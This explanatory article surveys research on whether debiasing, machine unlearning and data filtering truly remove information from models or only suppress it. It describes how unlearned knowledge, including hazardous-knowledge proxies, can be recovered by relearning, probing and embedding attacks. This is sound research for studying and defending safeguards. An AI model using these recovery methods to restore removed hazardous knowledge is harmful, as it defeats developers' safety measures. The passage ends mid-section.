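# Suppression without removal in debiasing, machine unlearning and training-data filtering

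## What it means to remove something from a model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text, and they pick up some information their developers don't want them to have: private details about named people, passages from copyrighted books, and technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Smaller models that screen job applications or sort images can detect a person's race, gender or age and use it in their decisions. Developers have tried to remove such information from models or prevent models from learning it, but researchers have then recovered much of what was supposedly gone. How serious this is depends on what "removal" was meant to achieve, and people in the field have used the word in rather different ways.

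### Weights, representations and training

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. To process a sentence, the network converts the words into lists of numbers, combines those lists with the weights of its first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and so on until the last layer produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The lists in between are the network's representations of the input. The network computes these temporary representations anew for each input, using the same weights every time.

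Training is the search for good weights. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs the network on a vast collection of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next word more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller dataset, for example to teach the model to follow instructions or decline certain requests.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, explains that a fact is spread over many weights and that the same weights serve many facts, so changing one fact can disturb others. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database. A developer can find and delete a document in the training data before training starts, but afterward nobody can identify that document's share of the weights.

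Developers can try to remove something from a model in three places. They can change its representations, the lists of numbers it computes, so that a personal attribute can no longer be detected in them. They can change the weights of a trained model through machine unlearning, which aims to remove chosen knowledge or skills, usually with the help of a forget set (examples of what the model should lose) and a retain set (examples of what it should keep). Or they can filter unwanted documents or words out of the data before training. With all three methods, what seemed to be gone has later been recovered. Researchers have predicted authors' traits from tweet representations that were trained to hide those traits, restored unlearned knowledge with a little fine-tuning, and taught filtered models the missing subject.

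### Suppression and removal

A small experiment with two languages shows the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of about 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before 100 weight updates, the model had largely stopped writing French, and anyone who looked only at its output would have concluded that the French was gone.

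Training on both languages then resumed, to test how quickly the model's predictions of French text would recover. They returned to their old level almost at once when training resumed from step 100 of the English-only phase, but recovery from step 1,000 or later took much more training, nearly as much as a model that had only ever been trained on English needed.

At step 100 the French was suppressed. *Suppression* means that the information or skill no longer shows in the test used, but someone can recover it with less effort than a model would need to learn it from nothing. *Removal* means that recovery takes as much effort as it would for a model that never had the information or skill. By that definition, the later versions of the model had come close to removal. The English-only model also learned French faster than a network with random weights did, presumably because the two languages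 share structure. Comparing it with the random network would therefore make it look as if it had suppressed French, even though it had never seen a French sentence.

Luo and colleagues also offer an explanation for the delay, based on a parallel experiment in which they deleted rules from an artificial grammar. Their optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the updates all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions vary randomly. Moving a given distance therefore takes time proportional to 1/η with consistent updates and 1/η² with random ones. Across three learning rates, the time for the deleted rules to disappear from the output scaled as 1/η, while the time for the representations behind them to decay scaled as 1/η². So fine-tuning directly changes what the model produces, and the underlying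 representations decay much later, through accumulated noise.

The grammar experiment also shows a problem with measuring removal by how much training recovery takes. Relearning became slower while the representations of the deleted rules were still almost perfectly readable, because the new training first had to undo the earlier training against using them. The simplest rules, which a random network learns within very few steps, took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch at every stage. This comparison comes from a single run, but in general quick recovery is good evidence that a model retained something, and slow recovery is weaker evidence of removal.

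### Who is reading, and with what budget

Whether something counts as removed also depends on what the person checking can see. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) used three unlearning methods to make networks that sort small photographs into ten classes forget one class. It compared the results with networks retrained from scratch without that class, adding the gap in accuracy on the remaining classes to the gap on the forgotten one. The three methods came within 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points of retraining. Simply blocking the class's label at the output, with the network itself unchanged, scored 0.09, so for someone who sees only the answers, it is as good as retraining.

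Someone with access to a network's representations can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a frozen representation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes for the forgotten class scored at least 0.98 after every unlearning method. They scored about as well (0.977) on networks retrained without that class. Features learned for the other nine classes were enough to separate the tenth, so the probe scores did not distinguish networks that had unlearned the class from networks never trained on it.

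Fine-tuning did distinguish the retrained networks from the treated ones. Muizz and colleagues gave each network ten updates, each with five images of the forgotten class mixed with images of the other classes. Afterwards, the retrained networks still recognised none of the forgotten class's test images, while networks treated with their own method recognised 37% and those treated with an older method recognised 68%.

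A stronger extraction method is not always a better test of whether something has been removed from a model. Some attacks on language models directly adjust the numbers that input words are converted into until the model produces a chosen answer. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* that this technique can produce text the model has never seen, because the attacker has in effect written the answer into the input. A claim of removal should therefore state which extraction methods it covers and what resources they may use. Some guarantees already specify the methods they cover. For example, a method that erases a concept from a model's representations may guarantee only that no linear classifier can detect it.

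### The never-trained reference

Because raw recovery is so hard to interpret, researchers usually compare a treated model with a *never-trained reference*: a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard formal version. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearned model. Training involves chance (the random starting weights, the order of the batches), so the comparison is between two probability distributions over possible weights. For every set R of possible weights, unlearning has to satisfy

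Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell unlearning from retraining, and when both are zero the two distributions are identical.

With this standard, nobody has to guess how poorly the model should perform on the removed material. Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows only how much it changed, as *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out, and damage to the model would also register as change. A comparison with the reference shows whether the change was the right one, including whether the model overshot by failing questions that the reference would have answered.

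The reference model is very expensive to build when the model is large, which is why people want unlearning. Its starting weights also matter. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by finding internal features specific to the forgotten class and turning them back up while the network ran. With most methods, the classifier recognized the class again. So did models retrained without the class from pretrained weights, because they already had the features from pretraining. A reference model avoids this problem only if its training starts from random weights.

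How an unlearned model compares with the reference can also depend on the dataset. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, after the same brief relearning, the unlearned models of handwritten digits produced less of the forgotten class than the reference did, while those of celebrity faces produced more. Sometimes the trained model does not contain enough information to determine the reference. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved that different datasets can yield the same trained model yet require very different models after the same deletion. In their simplest case, a learner keeps only one boundary point from its data. If that point is deleted, the correct new boundary depends on examples the learner did not keep.

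The main weakness of the reference is conceptual, and better engineering would not fix it. A model never trained on the deleted data may still work out what that data would have taught it, so matching the reference does not show that the knowledge is gone. If the deleted example is a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair, a model trained without it will not call that cat a chair, so deletion changes the answer. But if the example is a correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat, a model trained without it will still recognise the cat because it has seen many others, and a perfect unlearning method should leave that ability alone. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling this kind of deletion "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the harder aim of matching a model that never saw any example of the concept.

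The distinction is useful, but applying it requires the difficult step of deciding which examples belong to the concept. For a general ability such as detecting edges in an image, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman, whose likeness a model may still produce after a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him. They also give the example of knowing how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may learn from a pattern across many documents, with no single document to delete.

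### Depth and intention

Shankar and colleagues sort the outcomes of unlearning into three levels and match each to the kind of attacker it can withstand.

| Level | State of the model | Attacker it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | Ordinary prompts no longer bring out the unwanted material, which may still be in the weights | Someone who can only send prompts, and does not search systematically |
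| Weakened representation | The internal traces are fainter, but partial recovery may still work | Nobody fully; it raises the cost for someone who knows the model's design and can relearn from a little data |
| True forgetting | Outputs and representations match those of a model trained without the forget set | Everyone, including someone who holds the weights |

The level of removal a developer needs depends on the threat. In the survey's scheme, suppressing the behaviour is enough to stop a chatbot reciting a copyrighted book, but memorised personal data requires weakening the representations, and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. None of the methods in the survey achieves true forgetting. In the terms used above, weakening a representation still counts as suppression if recovering the knowledge takes less effort than learning it afresh.

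The bottom row of the table is slightly overstated, because someone who has the weights of a model that was never trained on a subject can still fine-tune it on that subject. If a model has truly forgotten the subject, an attacker has no head start, and how much that matters depends on how hard it is to teach the model the subject from outside material. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can fine-tune them.

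Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate knowledge, most often by running training in reverse on the forget set. Suppression-intended methods are meant to keep the model from revealing knowledge that may remain, for example by training it to reply "I don't know" or by filtering its output. Bogen and colleagues use the two words differently, with "removal" concerning the influence of training data on the weights and "suppression" concerning what the model produces.

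Ren and colleagues conclude that methods intended to remove information mostly end up suppressing it. In one experiment they describe, researchers taught a model facts about invented authors and made it unlearn some of them. They then compared the model's representations of questions about authors it should have kept, authors it had unlearned, and authors it had never been taught about. If unlearning had removed the information, questions about the unlearned authors should have looked like questions about the unfamiliar ones. Instead, they formed a separate cluster, far from the other two. The model still distinguished the unlearned authors, and used this as a cue to answer badly. Adding a question about one of them to an ordinary question also spoiled the answer to the ordinary question.

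Debiasing, unlearning and filtering all seem to leave something that can be recovered with enough effort, and it is unclear whether they do so for one reason or three. The answer matters for two proposals for advanced AI that rely on something being truly absent from the system. One would keep out hazardous knowledge, and the other would keep out human models, meaning whatever in the system predicts human judgements, preferences or behaviour. Can developers achieve that kind of absence, and what would they have to give up?

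## Debiased representations and the attributes that come back

Leaving race out of a credit model's inputs does little to stop its decisions from varying with race if the inputs include anything the applicant has written, because vocabulary, spelling and subject matter correlate with a writer's race, gender and age. Debiasing methods therefore try to remove the protected attribute from the model's representation of the applicant. If nothing can predict the attribute from that representation, no decision based on the representation can vary with the attribute.

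A network may represent race even if nobody trained it to recognise race, because each new input brings in the information again. A model never trained on the attribute is therefore not much help as a reference, and researchers in this area compare with guessing instead. They call an attribute *guarded* if no probe in a stated class can predict it from the representation better than chance, and say that it *leaks* if some probe can. A probe can be anything from a simple weighted sum to a neural network, and much of the disagreement about whether debiasing works arises because people tried different probes.

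### Training against an adversary

In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains three networks together. The encoder h turns an input x, such as a tweet, into a representation h(x). The task classifier c uses the representation to predict the label y that the developer cares about, for example whether the tweet is happy or sad. The adversary, adv, uses the same representation to predict the protected attribute z. Let L be the loss, a number that is low when a prediction is confident and right, and high when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to lower

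L(adv(h(x)), z)

and adjusts the weights of the encoder and the task classifier to lower

L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z).

Because of the minus sign, anything in the representation that helps the adversary raises the second expression, so the encoder moves towards representations that are useful for the task but not for the adversary.

Developers usually get both updates from one pass through the network, using a gradient-reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed in 2015. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training algorithm computes these slopes backwards, from the output towards the input. The reversal layer g_λ sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward it passes the representation on unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The adversary therefore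 gets the ordinary gradient and improves at predicting z, while the encoder gets the same gradient with its sign flipped and moves in the direction that makes the adversary worse. A larger λ makes this push stronger. With the layer in place, the whole procedure fits into one objective:

min over h, c and adv of L(c(h(x)), y) + L(adv(g_λ(h(x))), z)

The "min" is a little misleading, since the flipped sign means that the encoder climbs the second term while the adversary descends it.

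The attribute may remain in the representation even when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training. Some earlier work on text reported only the adversary's score.

### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this with a classifier that was not used in the training. They trained each encoder on one of two harmless tasks: predicting a tweet's sentiment, labelled from emojis that were then deleted, or predicting whether the tweet mentioned another user, with the mentions deleted. The protected attributes were race, gender and age, each reduced to two groups. The race labels were predicted from the author's location and words, and they separate African-American English from Standard American English, so "race" here is close to dialect and unusually easy to predict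 from text.

They balanced the data so that each group wrote half of the tweets under every task label. Random guessing therefore predicts the attribute with 50% accuracy, and an encoder gains nothing on the task by using race as a stand-in for sentiment. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary (one hidden layer of 300 units) and the same training and test sets.

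| Task and attribute | Attribute accuracy, network trained directly on it | Attacker, ordinary task encoder | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

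The ordinary sentiment encoder was not trained to predict race, and its labels were balanced so that race did not help predict sentiment. An attacker could still predict race from its representations with 64.5% accuracy. With DeepMoji, a popular encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, attackers reached 84.7% accuracy for race, about the same as a network trained for that purpose. These results suggest that leaving a trait, or a whole model of human behaviour, out of the training objective may not keep it out of the system.

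Adversarial training helped, but much less than one would expect from the adversary's score. In all four settings, the adversary ended up around 50% and the attacker well above it. For sentiment and race, the adversary scored 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, and the attacker then reached 56.0%. For gender, adversarial training removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points by which the attacker had exceeded chance.

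With 10,000 test tweets, luck would shift a score of 50% by only about half a point, so an accuracy of 56% shows a real leak. The test was also hard for the attacker, because it had to learn from the same tweets on which the encoder had trained against the adversary. On 166,000 tweets that had not been part of the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. This shows that the representation was not guarded, though it doesn't show that the task classifier used race, and the attacker may partly have learned the distinction afresh.

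### Stronger adversaries

To test whether a stronger adversary would remove the leak, Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once, each with different starting weights. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary beat the original one, and attackers scored between 56.2% and 58.1%. Raising λ to 3 made the leak worse (60.2%), and at λ = 5 the task classifier did no better than guessing. The attacker scored 57.4% against two adversaries and 54.8% against five, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task.

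Some of the changes worked better for the other attributes. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy for gender from 58.5% to 54.1% and lowered task accuracy by 1.3 points. The largest λ reduced the attacker's accuracy for age from 57.3% to 53.2% and lowered task accuracy by 3.5 points. No setting was best in every case, and none stopped the leak completely. On data deliberately skewed so that race correlated with sentiment, larger adversaries did worse than the standard one. Five adversaries again did best, but the attacker still reached 58.6%, and sentiment accuracy fell to 71.5%, from 79.5% without an adversary.

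### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The encoder learns to defeat one particular adversary in its current state. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the representation is a single number, +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the adversary predicts the group from its sign. The encoder can defeat this adversary by swapping the signs. The adversary then adapts, the encoder swaps them back, and so on. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time. But a new classifier trained on the encoder frozen at any point will be right every time, because the signs no longer change.

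Adversarial training would work if the adversary could represent any function and reached its best possible performance before each update of the encoder. A real adversary has a limited architecture and always lags somewhat behind the encoder. But this lag may not fully explain why the attributes remain recoverable. Elazar and Goldberg also tried giving the adversary new random weights at intervals, and letting it train alone for a while before its gradients reached the encoder, and neither did better than their other variants. They also ruled out simple overfitting, because new attackers could recover the attributes even from the training tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%. The tweets that attackers repeatedly classified correctly contained rarer words, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training updates the encoder's entries for rare words too seldom to remove the attributes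 from them.

Using a fresh classifier is a much better test, but it can also miss information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe a representation from which newly trained neural networks could predict the protected attribute no better than chance, while a support vector machine, which can draw very irregular boundaries, was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers compressed the representation into fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there before, but the networks had trouble learning to use it. An attacker's score is therefore a lower limit on the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg's 56.0% is what one small network could extract, and another classifier might have extracted more.

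### Erasure with a guarantee

However many classifiers fail to recover an attribute from a representation, another might succeed, so some researchers have looked for removal methods that come with a proof. The first proofs covered linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

Iterative nullspace projection, from 2020, starts by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute. The classifier's weights define a direction w in the space of representations, and the method removes the component of each representation x along w by replacing x with x − (w·x / w·w) w. That classifier can then no longer separate the groups. A new linear classifier may still predict the attribute from another direction, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer predict the attribute.

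LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from 2023, linearly erases an attribute in one step. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the condition behind it. A representation linearly guards a two-valued attribute exactly when both groups have the same average representation. If the averages are equal, every linear score has the same average, m, in both groups. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a spread of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Within each group, a linear classifier would therefore do at least as well by giving everyone the score m, and a score that is the same for everyone contains no information about the attribute.

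Many transformations would make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least, in terms of average squared distance. For a representation E with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

r(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the representation and rescales it so that all directions vary equally and independently. P then selects the component along the one direction that covaries with the attribute. The formula converts this component back to the original scale and subtracts it from the representation. For a two-valued attribute, LEACE removes at most one direction, out of 768 in many common models.

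LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the attribute is their product, z = ab. The attribute is +1 at the points (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at the points (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Each pair of points averages to (0, 0). Because the averages match, LEACE returns the representation unchanged. A linear classifier trained in the usual way gives every input the same score and is right 50% of the time, while a classifier that multiplies the two coordinates is right 100% of the time.

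Even for linear classifiers, linear guardedness covers only convex losses, and a plain count of mistakes is not convex. A straight line drawn by hand, with only (+1, +1) on the positive side, can therefore get three of the four points right without violating the guarantee.

Real representations behave rather like the product example. He and colleagues applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured leakage as the chance that a reader ranks a random image with the attribute above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear reader scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On new images, linear readers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, because averages estimated from one sample don't exactly match those of another. Small neural networks averaged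 between 0.863 and 0.903.

### Erasing against nonlinear readers

Linear erasure can be extended by first computing many nonlinear combinations of the numbers, such as products, and then applying the erasure to those. Several methods do this with kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs would be in terms of these combinations without computing each combination. Akbari and colleagues point out that this only guards the attribute against readers that are linear in the new space. A reader that uses the combinations nonlinearly can still recover the attribute. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still described nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

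Saillenfest and Lemberger look for a projection that gives the two groups the same distribution of representations, including its average, spread and shape. If the match were perfect, no classifier could predict the group from the representations better than chance. They also object to earlier methods that use invertible transformations, since anyone who knows such a transformation can undo it.

That worry is justified, at least for a related technique. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) studied methods that shift a language model's representations from toxic to non-toxic. After the most effective invertible method was applied, new classifiers identified which representations had originally been toxic with 71.3% accuracy, roughly what the topic of the text alone would allow. Inverting the shift raised accuracy to 84.9%, close to the 86.8%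 for unaltered representations.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains an encoder to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. With n examples, the measure is

(1/n²) trace(K H L H),

where K contains the similarity of every pair of representations, L contains the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when people in the same group also tend to have similar representations. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, which rules out every reader. Obliviator lowers the measure in many small rounds. Between rounds, it rearranges the representation so that information unrelated to the attribute is easier to preserve.

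Akbari and colleagues tested each method with ten readers and reported the best reader's score. They used BERT representations of tweets labelled for race and biographies labelled for gender. The best of the earlier methods left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance when it had not, depending on the dataset. Obliviator brought accuracy close to chance in every case, but progress slowed near the end. On the biographies with fine-tuned BERT, the version that also uses profession labels took about five minutes to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 63%, and another 93 minutes to reach chance.

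### What erasure costs

How much removing an attribute lowers task accuracy depends heavily on how strongly the attribute correlates with the task. Akbari and colleagues varied this correlation in a set of tweets. In the most skewed version, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The table shows sentiment accuracy as Obliviator lowered the accuracy of race prediction. This version of Obliviator did not use the sentiment labels.

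| Larger group's share of each sentiment class | Before erasure | Race at 75% | Race at 65% | Race at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment are uncorrelated, hiding race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point. At 80% skew, the drop is almost 15 points. Some loss is expected, because sentiment is itself evidence of race in the skewed data. If a reader can tell the sentiment with accuracy s, and its mistakes are unrelated to race, it can guess the race that usually goes with that sentiment and be right with probability 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s). Keeping this probability down to 55% means keeping s at about 58%, which is roughly Obliviator's final sentiment accuracy. But when race can be guessed with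 65% accuracy, the same formula allows a sentiment accuracy of 75%, and Obliviator's had already fallen to 64.1% at that point. If the test tweets had the same skew, a good part of the loss came from the method rather than the problem itself.

The newer results of Simai and colleagues support this. They trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each representation X into a code Z and a decoder network reconstructs X. Their decoder also receives the protected attribute C, so it can reconstruct X fully even if Z contains nothing about C. The training objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between Z and C, measured as in Obliviator.

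On the BERT biographies, with gender accuracy at about 56% (always guessing "male" gives 53.7%), this method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept it at about 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. Profession accuracy on the original representations was 80.5%, so near-complete erasure of gender lowered it by about 6 points with the new method and by around 20 or more with Obliviator. The results also depend on the model. With representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model, the new method kept profession accuracy at 76.3% with gender accuracy at 57%. These figures are favourable because Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, but they did the same for the competing methods.

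### What a nonlinear guarantee requires

Simai and colleagues also give conditions under which their method would be perfect. They assume that each representation combines the protected attribute C with everything else, U, that U and C are statistically independent, and that different combinations of U and C always give different representations. Under these assumptions, if the decoder reconstructs every representation exactly from Z and C, and Z is independent of C, then Z contains all of U and nothing about C. No other code independent of C could then keep more information about the input.

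The proof rests on one identity. For any code Z that the encoder computes from X and that is independent of C,

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The left side is the information that the code retains about the input. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about the input given only the attribute, and it does not depend on the encoder. H(X | Z, C) is the uncertainty that remains given the code as well. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, which maximizes the retained information.

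The theorem shows that nothing else need be lost when Z and C are independent. But it assumes that independence, which is the same as assuming that no reader can succeed, so it does not prove that training erases anything. In the paper's experiments, the trained encoder came close to independence but did not fully reach it. A statistical test for dependence between the code and race was run on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets from the mention task. With samples of 1,000 tweets, it found no dependence. With samples of 5,000, it found dependence in 13 of the 20, where false alarms alone would account for about one. On the original BERT representations, it found dependence in all 20 samples even at 1,000 tweets. Accuracy also varied by reader. On the same task, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, while a simple method that looks up the most similar tweets reached 57.3%.

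The assumption that U and C are independent is harder to satisfy, since gender is related to profession and dialect to subject matter. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if the rest of the representation reveals the attribute, no method can preserve the rest fully and also erase the attribute completely. In a simulation, they made one of three hidden factors depend increasingly on the attribute, and the code gradually lost that factor. The two unrelated factors survived almost intact, and accuracy at predicting the attribute from the code stayed near chance throughout.

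### Conditional leakage

Even perfect erasure leaves some information about an attribute when the attribute correlates with other information that the representation keeps. *Global* erasure makes the representation independent of the attribute across the whole population. *Conditional leakage* means that the representation still reveals something about the attribute among people who share the same task label. He and colleagues proved for two-valued labels that, if the task label and the attribute correlate, a representation with perfect global erasure must either contain no information about the task or leak conditionally.

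Their main example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The hospital does not want to reveal which patients have a chest tube, since that discloses past treatment. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. If there is no conditional leakage, any test based on the representation comes out positive with some probability p₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and p₀ for the others, whether or not they have a tube. The share of positives is then 0.88p₁ + 0.12p₀ among patients with a tube and 0.11p₁ + 0.89p₀ among those without. Global erasure requires these shares to be equal, so 0.77(p₁ − p₀) = 0, which means p₁ = p₀ and the test cannot detect a collapsed lung. Under global erasure, a useful test therefore has to come out positive at different rates for patients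 with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

The argument holds however the eraser works and however capable the reader is, so better methods can't get around it. He and colleagues note that part of it was already known from research on fair classification, which showed that a useful decision generally can't be independent of group membership both overall and among people with the same true outcome. For example, a system might sort CVs into two professions with different shares of women. If its representation is perfectly independent of gender and still informative about profession, it must treat men and women in the same profession somewhat differently.

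Conditional leakage is possible even when the representation is uncorrelated with the attribute. If the developer in the product example deletes coordinate a and keeps only b, no reader can predict the attribute ab from the representation, because b is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the attribute is. But anyone who learns a from another source can multiply it by b and recover the attribute every time.

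The proof doesn't establish how large the leak has to be, and it may be small. On the biographies, Obliviator reduced a measure of the gap in a classifier's performance between men and women in the same profession from 0.157 to 0.046. The leak was large on the chest X-rays, but there He and colleagues were testing LEACE, which only erases linearly. LEACE passed two common checks. A linear reader scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, and the best reader of the representation alone scored 0.804 for chest tubes, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, readers still scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Only about 34 images in each test set showed a tube but no collapsed lung, so the exact figure is uncertain.

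LEACE also made the representations less useful for diagnosis. The score of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell by only 0.021. To equalise the averages, LEACE had to cancel part of the difference between healthy and collapsed lungs, and only linear detectors depend on that difference. He and colleagues modified LEACE to equalise the averages separately within each diagnosis. The linear detector recovered to 0.865, and conditional leakage stayed about the same, at 0.767. However, the modified version no longer hides the association between tubes and collapsed lungs, which anyone who knows the diagnosis could infer anyway. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the hospital promised its patients. Neither version prevents a nonlinear model from detecting the tubes. Where that matters, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure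 within each diagnosis, which they do not provide, or restrictions on who may use the data.

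## Machine unlearning and how quickly knowledge returns

Machine unlearning targets knowledge stored in a model's weights, such as a language or a set of facts, rather than an attribute present in every new input. A reference model never trained on that knowledge is therefore a useful standard again, and researchers can measure how much faster the unlearned model relearns the knowledge than the reference model learns it.

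### Three unlearning objectives

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on the sum of two losses, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. The retain loss limits side effects. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that unlearning one person or brand can damage what the model knows about another that seems unrelated.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token. If L_forget and L_retain are the averages of this loss over the two sets, GradDiff minimises

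−L_forget + L_retain.

Training makes the true continuation of a forget text less probable by changing whichever weights most affect the predictions. The first term can fall without limit, so the developer has to decide when to stop training.

Entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) has a definite target. It minimises

L_uniform + L_retain,

where L_uniform is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions on forget texts and a uniform distribution. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. A model that reaches the target gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, as if it had no idea what comes next.

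Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the representations in the middle of the network. Let h(t) be the representation of token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the representation that the original model computed there. RMU minimises

‖h(t) − c·u‖² on forget texts, plus ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on retain texts,

where u is a random direction, fixed in advance, and c sets its length. Training pushes the representations of all forget texts towards the same meaningless vector, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. RMU appeared in 2024 alongside WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

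Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU to a small model that had learned English and Korean. Within 100 updates, GradDiff raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1, while the loss on English went from 4.94 to 5.08. MaxEnt raised the Korean loss to 12.4 and the English loss to 4.99. Uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5, so MaxEnt almost exactly reached its target of uniform guessing, and GradDiff made the model far worse at Korean than that. RMU did less well on this model. Its gentlest setting raised the Korean loss only to 7.3 but raised the English loss to 5.46.

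The GradDiff and MaxEnt models appeared from their output to have lost their Korean with almost no damage to their English. But none of the three objectives contains a term for what remains in the weights, so suppressing knowledge can score as well as removing it.

### Recovering some facts by retraining on others

Researchers can rarely afford to train a second large language model without the data to be unlearned, for comparison. Deeb and Roger introduced a test that doesn't need one in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of historical events, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They made a model unlearn both groups, fine-tuned it on T, and tested it on V. Since T contains no clues to V, accuracy on V well above chance must come from information that was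 still in the weights after unlearning.

The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Consider whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would in a world where the other year was correct. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which is zero when the weights contain no information about the answer.

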